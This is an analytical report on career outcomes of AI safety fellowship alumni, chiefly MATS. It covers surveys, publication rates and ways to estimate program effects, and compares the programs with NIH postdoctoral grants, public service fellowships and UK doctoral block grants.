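The 5.1 follow-up covers one small group, but in 2024 MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Adding those together gives 78% still in the field, but the response rate makes that figure very uncertain. There must have been about 157 alumni, and 56 of those who replied were doing alignment research. The true figure could range from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing so, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but alumni who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form, so 78% is probably too high.

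The split between jobs and independent research matters more here than the total. Nearly three in ten were doing research without an employer and would often have needed grants or savings to live on. One, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, wrote that short-term grants were "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met through MATS made a great difference.

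Of the alumni surveyed, 54% had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Even so, 39% of alumni said job recommendations would help them, and 46% wanted more connections to collaborators.

MATS ran another survey in 2025. Its analysis uses 106 replies and shows how many alumni had received funding after the program. Combining the main programs with their extensions gives:

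| Last MATS cohort | Replies | Had received funding since |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 5.1 | 20 | 90% |
| 6.0 and 6.1 | 23 | 65% |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 30 | 30% |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 33 | 21% |

A lower funding rate among newer MATS alumni does not by itself show that grants had become much harder to get. Newer alumni had had less time to apply, and many no longer needed an outside grant because MATS had begun paying for extensions. MATS also counted a blank answer as no funding.

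The same analysis has problems with its data on employers. It puts 91% of the 6.0 alumni at frontier companies and 100% at AI safety organisations, which are unlikely to both be true of their current jobs. Its text gives a much lower range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. The answers were probably miscoded, so the employer figures are best ignored and the funding figures treated with caution.

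### Is 75% worse than 80%?

When Kidd was raising money for the 2026 programs, he said that 80% of pre-2025 MATS alumni worked on AI safety. The later call for summer 2026 gave a figure of about 80% for alumni, with no cut-off date. MATS now advertises that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

The rate could have dropped without anyone leaving the field. The newer figure includes people who finished in 2025, some of whom would still have been looking for work. Judging by the number of fellows mentors evaluated, these 2025 graduates make up roughly two fifths of the alumni in the newer figure. If 80% of the older alumni still work in the field, a rate of 67.5% among the 2025 graduates would bring the average down to 75%. MATS may also have changed what it counts. Its description went from "AI safety" to "alignment, transparency, and security", and it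 has not published a definition for either figure.

Other programs advertise similar numbers. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that more than 80% of Astra's first cohort work full time in AI safety, and LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. More than 35% of past fellows in the Anthropic program have joined the company full time.

| Program | Figure | Who and what it covers |
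|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% | Pre-2026 alumni now working in the field |
| Constellation (Astra) | Over 80% | First cohort, now in full-time AI safety roles |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni who have gone on to work in the field |
| Anthropic | Over 35% | Past fellows who joined Anthropic full time |

A funder cannot rank the programs by these figures. Astra's first cohort was in winter 2023–24, so its members have had more than two years to find jobs. LASR's wording could include someone who worked in AI safety for a year and then left. Anthropic counts only its own hires, and says many other fellows went on to do safety research elsewhere. It used to report that over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer. Some people turn offers down, so comparing that figure with the current one does not show that Anthropic has become less willing to hire.

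### From one fellowship to another

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the broadest public attempt to track fellows across programs. Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs and recorded which other fellowships they had done. The table leaves out the two smallest programs, Tarbell and IAPS, where no one had gone on to another fellowship.

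| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 20.2% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 17.3% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 14.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 10.2% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 9.7% |
| MATS | 218 | 6.9% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 11.1% |

These rates are probably too low. Some people were still in their first fellowship, and Clay suspects that people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles. The dataset also misses anyone who did not list their fellowship on LinkedIn.

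Clay was surprised that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship, because none of the nine programs is designed to be much more senior than the rest. A second one did not seem very efficient to Clay. One reader replied that a fellowship is a mixture of mentoring and money for a career change, and that some people need six months instead of three. Both could be right, because a second fellowship with a different mentor may be what someone needs, but it can also be the only paid research they can find. The dataset does not distinguish between these cases.

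*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives a good example of the helpful kind, the career of the grantmaker's colleague Catherine Brewer. Brewer spent a summer on ERA's fellowship, then did GovAI's, which she found even more useful, and applied to Coefficient Giving when she was graduating. Clay found 13 people who had done both fellowships. Only one other pair, MATS and SPAR, had as many.

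The gap between ERA and MATS is too large to be luck. Clay takes it as a sign that ERA comes earlier in people's careers, which is consistent with fewer ERA fellows having done a fellowship before. Extensions may also explain some of the gap, because a MATS fellow who needs six more months can usually stay at MATS, and that would not show up as a second fellowship. A fellow whose program offers no extension has to apply elsewhere, where new staff and mentors have to evaluate them from the beginning.

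### Frontier companies and new organisations

Some donors worry that the people they help train will end up making AI more powerful. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents, or 1.4%, reported working on AI capabilities. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it because some of the people counted had not finished the program during the study period.

For transparency, MATS also listed two more alumni from the relevant period who had answered after the cut-off. According to the EA Forum version of the survey, one of the three was helping safety-related start-ups at an incubator, and the other two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. One of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. Including the late answers would raise the figure to 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought that would be misleading because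 other alumni who did not work on capabilities had also answered late.

Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his dataset, about 30, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may work in policy or operations rather than capabilities. A reader asked for a breakdown by company and role, which would be much more useful. Clay also estimated that about 80% of all the alumni were still in AI safety, but he did so quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without formally defining a safety job.

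A good definition would be hard to write. Kidd argues that all safety research also advances capabilities to some extent, because people are more willing to use a system they can control. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety and which helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Two people with the same job at Anthropic could reasonably answer the survey differently.

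Fellows can also start something new. Kidd told donors that 10% of pre-2025 alumni had founded AI safety organisations or teams. An earlier call for applicants gave the same percentage for co-founders of active start-ups. A team within a company is not a start-up, so at least one of these descriptions must be imprecise. The number of organisations is also smaller than the number of founders, since several alumni can start one together. Still, founders are particularly valuable if jobs are scarce, because they can hire other fellows.

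### Publications

Publication record was the most common obstacle at the end of the winter program, so the number of fellows who publish matters. MATS groups papers by each person's last cohort, and the table uses its counts from May 2026.

| Cohort | Published, main program only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
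| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | – |

The low rates at the bottom mostly reflect how little time those fellows had to publish, as MATS warns. A fair comparison would count what each cohort had published after the same period, such as 18 months, but MATS has not released those figures.

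In every cohort with figures, fellows who took an extension had a publication rate 10 to 32 percentage points higher than those who didn't. Selection probably explains part of the gap, but the fellows thought the extra time mattered. Those on extension 5.1 said they had only begun to build momentum in the ten-week main program and were far from having publishable results.

What counts as a publication also varies. In the 2024 survey, 68% of alumni had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. In the 5.1 follow-up, about 75% had published a paper, post or codebase. Its summary says 57% of that 75% had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of the whole group, but its body says 57% of the whole group had a peer-reviewed paper. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the program. An employer that wants peer-reviewed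 papers would give some of these figures much less weight than others.

### Did the fellowships cause any of this?

A funder can learn very little about a program's effect from the share of its alumni who work in AI safety, because fellows had already shown enough interest and ability to be selected over hundreds of others. If that share is 80%, the program may have added 50 people to the field for every 100 fellows, or only 10, depending on whether 30% or 70% of all fellows would have entered it anyway.

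Kidd thinks the alternative to a program is usually bad. He says junior researchers would otherwise apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He adds that many rejected applicants are very proficient and still cannot find anything better. This suggests that a place makes a real difference, but it also means MATS had many other capable people to choose from. If any one fellow had not taken part, someone nearly as good would probably have taken the place.

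Some fellows would otherwise have joined another fellowship. One winter 2023–24 fellow wrote that without MATS they would have done Astra, and without Astra they would have continued their PhD. If MATS and Astra each asked only about their own program, both would miss that this person would have continued their PhD if neither program had existed.

Marius Hobbhahn's career shows how hard it is to divide credit among funders. In 2022 he began doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then paused his PhD and joined MATS in early 2023, where he developed a research agenda and met some of his first colleagues. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS, but he also calls the personal grants super important because they removed his excuses for not doing the work. Philanthropists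 supplied Apollo's starting money. Each funder could claim that Apollo depended on its grant, and all of them could be right, but adding up their claims would count Apollo several times. The direct grant and the fellowship also worked well together, so replacing one with the other might have worked less well.

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked about their influences in general rather than about a particular program. University groups were the most common answer, with 25% naming them among their top four influences, while only six people (2%) named MATS. The low figure for MATS is weak evidence about the program today, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started, and the funder found respondents partly through organisations it supported. Still, the survey suggests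 that other people may already have done much of the persuading by the time someone applies to a fellowship.

In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had helped by increasing their skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. MATS wrote in its commentary that connections and credentials dominated, but skills were the most common answer. The difference matters because better skills make someone a better researcher wherever they go, whereas a better CV may mostly help them get a job ahead of someone equally good.

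### Comparing fellows with near misses

Without a lottery, the best evidence would come from comparing fellows with applicants who almost got in, as Thomas-Walters proposed. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put another 63 applicants on a waiting list. The weakest applicants who received offers were probably quite similar to those on the waiting list, so a large difference between their later careers would be hard to explain by ability alone.

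A researcher could do it like this:

1. Choose the outcomes before looking at any data, such as a full-time safety research job two years later.
2. Match each waitlisted applicant with someone who narrowly got an offer, from the same stream where possible.
3. Look up both groups in public records, because rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey from MATS.
4. Have someone who does not know which people were fellows decide which jobs count.

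Suppose 80% of the fellows had safety jobs two years later, compared with 60% of the near misses. The best estimate of the program's effect would be 20 percentage points. At the general support grant's $59,000 per fellow, the cost would be about $74,000 per fellow working in the field if MATS took credit for all of them, but $295,000 for each additional person it brought into the field. A funder should compare the second figure, which might still be good value, with other uses of the money.

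With 63 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 16 percentage points. Combining three cohorts of the same size would reduce it to about 9. MATS already has application records from several earlier cohorts, so it would not have to wait until 2028 for the results. However, mentors ranked people differently in those cohorts.

Some near misses will get into MATS later, since it routinely accepts people who have applied several times. The researcher should leave them in the near-miss group, because excluding them would remove some of its strongest members and make the program look better than it is. Keeping them in understates the benefit of attending MATS, and so do the others who went to Astra or Pivotal. The result would then measure the value of getting into MATS in that round, compared with whatever people do when they don't.

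Competition for jobs is a harder problem. If a safety organisation has one vacancy and hires a fellow instead of a near miss, the hire counts as a success for MATS in the comparison, even though the field has no more researchers than if the near miss had been hired. This happens less often if Kidd is right that organisations leave jobs unfilled because they cannot find good enough people. A researcher could get some idea of how often by asking employers whether they would otherwise have hired another candidate or nobody.

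### Longer support after the program

MATS has mainly responded by funding fellows for longer. Its extension lasted four months in 2024 and now lasts 6 to 12. The share of fellows in MATS's publication records who reached the extension also rose, from 44% in cohort 6 to 63% in cohort 7 and 78% in cohort 8. Most fellows in recent cohorts therefore had considerably longer than three months before they needed other income.

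Funding fellows for longer is useful if their main problem is an unfinished paper. It does less for someone who lacks engineering or management experience, and the money could instead pay for new fellows. But many alumni have struggled to find jobs, so supporting fewer people for longer seems reasonable, at least until someone shows that a larger intake would also find work.

After extension 5.1, MATS said it wanted to improve career coaching. Its staff had found that unemployed alumni often had no backup when their first plan failed, or struggled to move from supervised research into industry. They proposed early identification of fellows at risk, such as those with visa problems or skill gaps, and helping them make a second plan while they were still being paid. They also considered peer support groups, since MATS has many alumni and few staff. These measures cost much less than another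 six months' stipend, and a fellow who starts looking for work in the second month of an extension has a better chance of finding it than one who starts after the extension ends.

The one-to-two-year residency offers much more security, but MATS designed it for senior researchers. Someone finishing a first fellowship would usually need to build a stronger record before getting a place, and would need another source of income in the meantime.

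## What have other fields learned from letting institutions choose trainees?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, has made both program grants and direct grants since 1975. The T32, a program grant, is a renewable award of up to five years to an institution, usually a university, which chooses the trainees. The F32, a direct grant, goes to an individual postdoctoral researcher, who has to find a supervisor and a host institution, write a research proposal and win an NIH competition. Either grant can support a postdoc for up to three years.

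NIH calls F32 holders "fellows" and T32 appointees "trainees". Its trainees are therefore the ones whose position resembles that of MATS fellows.

### T32 and F32 compared

*The Career Achievements of National Research Service Award Postdoctoral Trainees and Fellows* (Mantovani, Look and Wuerker, 2006), an evaluation commissioned by NIH, tracked people with research doctorates whom NIH supported between 1975 and 1992. Of these, universities chose the 13,894 who had only a T32 place, and NIH chose the 7,720 who had only an F32. The main measure of success was the R01, NIH's standard grant for running an independent research project. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

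| Group | Applied for an R01 within ten years | Applicants who won one | Share of whole group who won one |
|---|---|---|---|
| F32 only | 45% | 61% | 27% |
| Both F32 and T32 | 46% | 57% | 26% |
| Rejected for an F32, no T32 | 30% | 54% | 16% |
| T32 only | 30% | 47% | 14% |
| Other postdocs | 20% | 49% | 10% |

T32 trainees did much worse than F32 holders at winning R01 grants, and slightly worse than people whom NIH had turned down. The groups differed much less in publications. F32 holders' papers were cited more often, but trainees seem to have published a little sooner. Comparing R01s may favour F32 holders, because the F32 and the R01 both require a proposal that expert reviewers judge, and F32 holders have already succeeded at this once.

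Comparing F32 and T32 researchers doesn't establish that NIH's reviewers choose better than universities do, because researchers also decide for themselves whether to apply for an F32. Someone who writes a proposal probably already wants to lead their own research. Rejected applicants had the same ambition, which may be why they kept up with the trainees. The T32 group also includes some people who took a T32 place after failing to get an F32.

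Among people who applied for an R01, F32 holders had about 1.8 times the trainees' odds of winning one within ten years. Mantovani and colleagues adjusted for differences in background, including field, the research intensity of the doctoral university and the time taken to finish the doctorate. The adjusted ratio, which covers a longer period, was about 1.6. So these factors explain little of the gap, but none of them directly measures ambition or the quality of someone's ideas.

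### How much of the difference is selection?

The best evidence on selection comes from *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023), which followed only people who applied for an F32 between 1996 and 2008. About 19% of those who received an F32 later won an R01 or equivalent grant, compared with 9% of those who did not.

The researchers dropped the weakest applications, then compared each F32 holder with the most similar unsuccessful applicants. The simplest version matched people on review score alone, and the fullest also matched them on background, the date of the decision and the NIH institute that made it. The gap shrank from 10.4 percentage points to between 2.6 and 4.6, so selection accounts for roughly 55% to 75% of the original difference. In a smaller sample, one version estimated an effect of 1 point, which was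 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This also gives a rough idea of why the share of R01 winners was 13 points higher among F32 holders than among T32 trainees. If an F32 adds 3 to 5 points compared with what applicants would otherwise do, and a T32 place is about as useful as those alternatives, selection explains the other 8 to 10 points. This split is approximate because the two studies cover different decades. "Selection" includes researchers' choice of route as well as NIH's choice of winners.

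T32 trainees look better when compared with other postdocs. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* found that former trainees at one institution were more likely than its other postdocs to get faculty jobs focused mainly on research. Selection could explain this too, since only about 5% of the institution's roughly 2,400 postdocs had a T32 place. Those trainees were spread over 33 programs, with fewer than four in each on average, so a T32 program there is closer in size to a MATS stream than to MATS as a whole.

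The main lesson for AI safety is to be suspicious of any simple comparison between MATS alumni and direct grant recipients. People who asked the LTFF for six months' pay had a project in mind and were willing to work alone, so if they later did more independent research than MATS fellows, that would not show that the LTFF's managers were better judges than MATS's mentors.

The size of the NIH effects transfers less well to AI safety. F32 applicants already had doctorates, and those rejected often took another postdoctoral job on a supervisor's grant. A software engineer whom MATS rejects may do no safety research at all, which could make a place at MATS more valuable than an F32. But MATS's main program lasts three months, while an F32 lasts about two years on average and a first T32 appointment must normally last at least nine months.

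Mantovani and colleagues found the strongest publication records among people with 25 to 36 months of support and the weakest among those with nine months or less. Some of the people who left early had presumably found a job or discovered that research did not suit them, so the extra time may not have caused all the difference. The finding still mildly supports MATS's decision to offer longer extensions.

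### Does writing the proposal help?

Heggeness and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit of an F32 comes from developing a proposal and defending it to a mentor. A T32 trainee may have equally original ideas but does not need to write them up as a grant application to get a place. The study does not test this explanation. Everyone it compares had written a proposal, so its estimates exclude any benefit from writing one.

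If the explanation is right, MATS fellows lost something when MATS began paying for extensions itself, because they still write research plans but no longer need to persuade an outside funder. This would matter most for the minority who want to live on grants, since someone who joins an AI company's safety team may never write another grant application.

NIH's experience also shows that direct applications can fall even when a funder still accepts them. Between 1998 and 2002, while Congress was doubling NIH's budget, new F32 applications fell from about 2,100 a year to 1,500. Heggeness and colleagues think researchers were joining their supervisors' better-funded projects instead of proposing their own. Applications rose again once the doubling ended. As AI safety fellowships grow, a fund like the Transformative AI Fund might similarly receive fewer unusual proposals, because people who could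 have written them had joined a fellowship stream instead.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compares F32 applicants who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed one, a comparison nobody has published for MATS. It uses all applications from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. Reviewers score each application. If NIH funds applications in order of score until the money runs out, the last person to get an award and the first to miss out should be almost equally good, so a difference in their later careers can be attributed to the award. This method is called regression discontinuity.

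Jacob and Lefgren found that an F32, which provides two years' support, led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression gave a similar result. The gain may look small because most of the runners-up were probably still doing research. The estimate therefore measures the value of an F32 over the next best option, and a funder of MATS would want the same comparison for MATS.

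Heggeness and colleagues dispute the method. NIH staff reread the best-scoring applications and consider how well each one fits their institute's priorities. About one decision in eight went against the order of the scores, and in some rounds one in five did. When staff use this much discretion, there is no clear score cutoff for comparing the people above and below it. Heggeness and colleagues' own matching method has a related weakness. If staff passed over someone because of a problem in the full application, the researchers could not see it, and the person's later failure would make the award look more useful than it was.

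Jacob and Lefgren's method would suit MATS offers even less well, because each stream ranks applicants by its own standards and offers are then made through a matching process. The central score has something like a cut-off, so one could compare applicants just above it with those just below. But in summer 2026 mentors ranked only 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth of the empirical applicants they saw, and not everyone they ranked got an offer. Suppose 14% of the people just above the cut-off got one, and a place at MATS raised someone's chance of a safety job by 20 points. The share of people who got safety jobs would then differ by less than 3 points between the two groups, which would be very hard to detect. Comparing people who got offers with those on the waiting list is more promising.

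The NIH studies also show how much the apparent cost of success depends on the comparison. At 2018 prices, an F32 cost about $120,000 over two years. Counting every F32 holder who later won an R01 as a success of the program gives a cost of about $625,000 per winner. Counting only the additional winners, using the estimate of 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, gives $2.6 million to $4.6 million. This range undervalues the F32, because many unsuccessful applicants were also paid from public grants and because an R01 is not the only worthwhile result. But the first figure is too low by at least a factor of four.

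### Fellows and finalists in government

A study of public service fellowships found a much bigger effect. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* describes Harvard research on more than 2,000 applicants to four American programs: the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows Program, the Public Rights Project, Govern for America and Foster America. The researchers compared fellows with finalists who had similar backgrounds and motivation but did not take part.

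The study used professional profiles from the data company Revelio Labs to follow careers for up to 19 years. It used difference-in-differences, which compares how each group's employment changed over time and so removes any gap that existed before the fellowship. This method assumes that employment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the fellowship.

In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then shrank, but fellows were still significantly more likely to work in government eight years after starting. The programs mostly changed where people worked. Fellows were not clearly more likely to be employed, and finalists more often went to universities, consultancies, law firms or other private companies.

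The approach would suit AI safety fellowships well. A program could follow its finalists through LinkedIn, as Christopher Clay did with fellows, and report results for each year after the program. If there is a large gap in the first year and none by the fifth, the fellowship has mainly helped people get their first job.

A 30-point effect would be much too optimistic a forecast for MATS. These four programs exist to bring people into government, a huge employer that can hire them. MATS brings people into a small field where, in late 2024, several alumni of its extension could not find work. Anthropic's fellowship is a closer parallel, because Anthropic also hires many of the fellows it trains. If some of the finalists had turned down a place for a better offer elsewhere, part of the gap would reflect their preferences rather than the effect of the fellowship.

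The two American results also suggest how much data MATS would need to detect an effect. One cohort as large as summer 2026's would be enough if the effect were as large as the one in government. For a 5-point effect, which is closer to the F32's, MATS would have to combine about ten such cohorts.

### Can an admissions committee predict a career?

MD-PhD programs train doctors for research careers, and it takes many years to find out whether a program chose its students well. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues tested whether standard application measures predict what happens to students. They had national data on 4,659 alumni and more detailed records on 593 graduates of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and the University of Pennsylvania.

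The measures included college grades, scores on the medical school admission test, the length of any gap between college and the program, age, sex, race and ethnicity. The outcomes included how long students took to graduate, where they eventually worked and how much of their time they said they spent on research. None of the measures, alone or in combination, predicted any of the outcomes, even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths.

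The MD-PhD study doesn't show that a program could ignore grades and do just as well, because even the bottom fifth of the alumni had satisfied an admissions committee. The same range restriction affects MATS's finding that its coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. The study still looks like stronger evidence of this pattern than MATS's result, because its sample is far larger and its outcomes are real careers.

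The F32 data are more useful on this point because they include people who were turned down. Most of the raw gap in R01s disappeared once Heggeness and colleagues compared people with similar scores and backgrounds, which suggests that reviewers could pick out applicants who would do well anyway. The reviewers read research proposals, references and publication records, which are much closer to the work than a college grade. Winning an R01, NIH's measure of later success, also depends on a panel's opinion of a proposal, so reviewers may partly have been predicting what other reviewers would like.

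AI safety has an extra problem because the field is so young. A medical school can look back at people it admitted decades ago, but MATS only began in late 2021. The skills its mentors need from fellows may already have changed, because AI systems now do much of the coding that its early tests measured. By the time anyone knows which 2022 applicants had the best careers, that may not help much in choosing new fellows.

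### Block grants in the UK

British research councils have gone further than NIH in letting institutions choose students. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) awards its main doctoral grants without a competition. According to UKRI's *EPSRC Doctoral Training Partnerships*, an algorithm sets each university's total based on the research funding it has already won competitively from EPSRC. The university then decides how to distribute the studentships, which pay for individual PhD students.

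This nearly eliminates the work of investigating each institution, because EPSRC reuses reviewers' earlier judgements of research projects. A similar formula in AI safety, such as basing each fellowship's budget on its mentors' past grants, would work badly at present. Many MATS mentors work at AI companies and have no reason to apply for philanthropic grants, and a new mentor with an unusual agenda would bring in almost no money. EPSRC's formula suits an old field with many universities and a long record of competitive grants.

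A formula like this also tends to send students wherever the research money already is, although EPSRC sets no limit on the number of universities. Other councils have used block grants to reach a lot of institutions:

- The Economic and Social Research Council announced 15 partnerships covering 89 institutions, as ESRC (2023) reported.
- The Science and Technology Facilities Council supports about 220 new studentships a year at more than 60 institutions, according to UKRI's *doctoral landscape award investments*. That is fewer than four each.
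- The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) introduced its partnerships in 2014, with awards to nine consortia as well as to Oxford and Cambridge individually.

So block grants need not concentrate students in a few places. But Times Higher Education's *Will funding cuts devalue arts and humanities PhDs in the UK?* reports that the AHRC is now funding far fewer studentships at fewer universities, and reserving a much higher proportion for challenges it chooses itself. Some observers fear that this will make a British doctorate less valuable.

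A funder can therefore take back control over topics after years of delegating it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the councils, now makes two kinds of award. Under its *Doctoral training investment framework*, universities with a "landscape" award define topics within broad disciplines, while "focal" awards pay for a concentration of students in areas that need one. Coefficient Giving could make the same distinction by giving MATS general support and paying separately for, say, ten places in agent foundations. That would secure places in the neglected area without Coefficient Giving having to choose the people.

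The councils have also been more willing than most AI safety programs to bring in outside evaluators. The Natural Environment Research Council hired a consultancy, Pye Tait, to survey people about its doctoral partnerships and centres, according to UKRI's *Cohort training review*. For the AHRC's scheme, CRAC's *Evaluation Of The AHRC's Doctoral Training Partnership Scheme* (2020) set out plans to interview the partnerships' directors and survey students and alumni. These methods can show whether the paperwork is a burden or whether students feel free to choose their topics, but not whether universities chose better students than the councils would have. Finding that out would require following the applicants who were rejected.

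Block grants also concentrate cuts in particular subjects. EPSRC runs centres for doctoral training, each focused on a particular research area, and cut their funding from £441 million in 2018 to at most £324 million in the next round. Times Higher Education's *Hundreds of science PhDs face axe as doctoral centres shuttered* put the loss at about 1,750 studentships over five years, which is equivalent to 35 centres of 50 students each. A council that funded students individually could have cut a few from every subject.

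EPSRC pays for only 40 of those 50 students and requires the institution to fund the other ten. AI safety funders could adopt this rule for streams led by staff at large AI companies. If the company had to pay for one fellow in five, the same philanthropic money would support slightly more fellows, and the company would have to show that it valued their work enough to pay for some of it.
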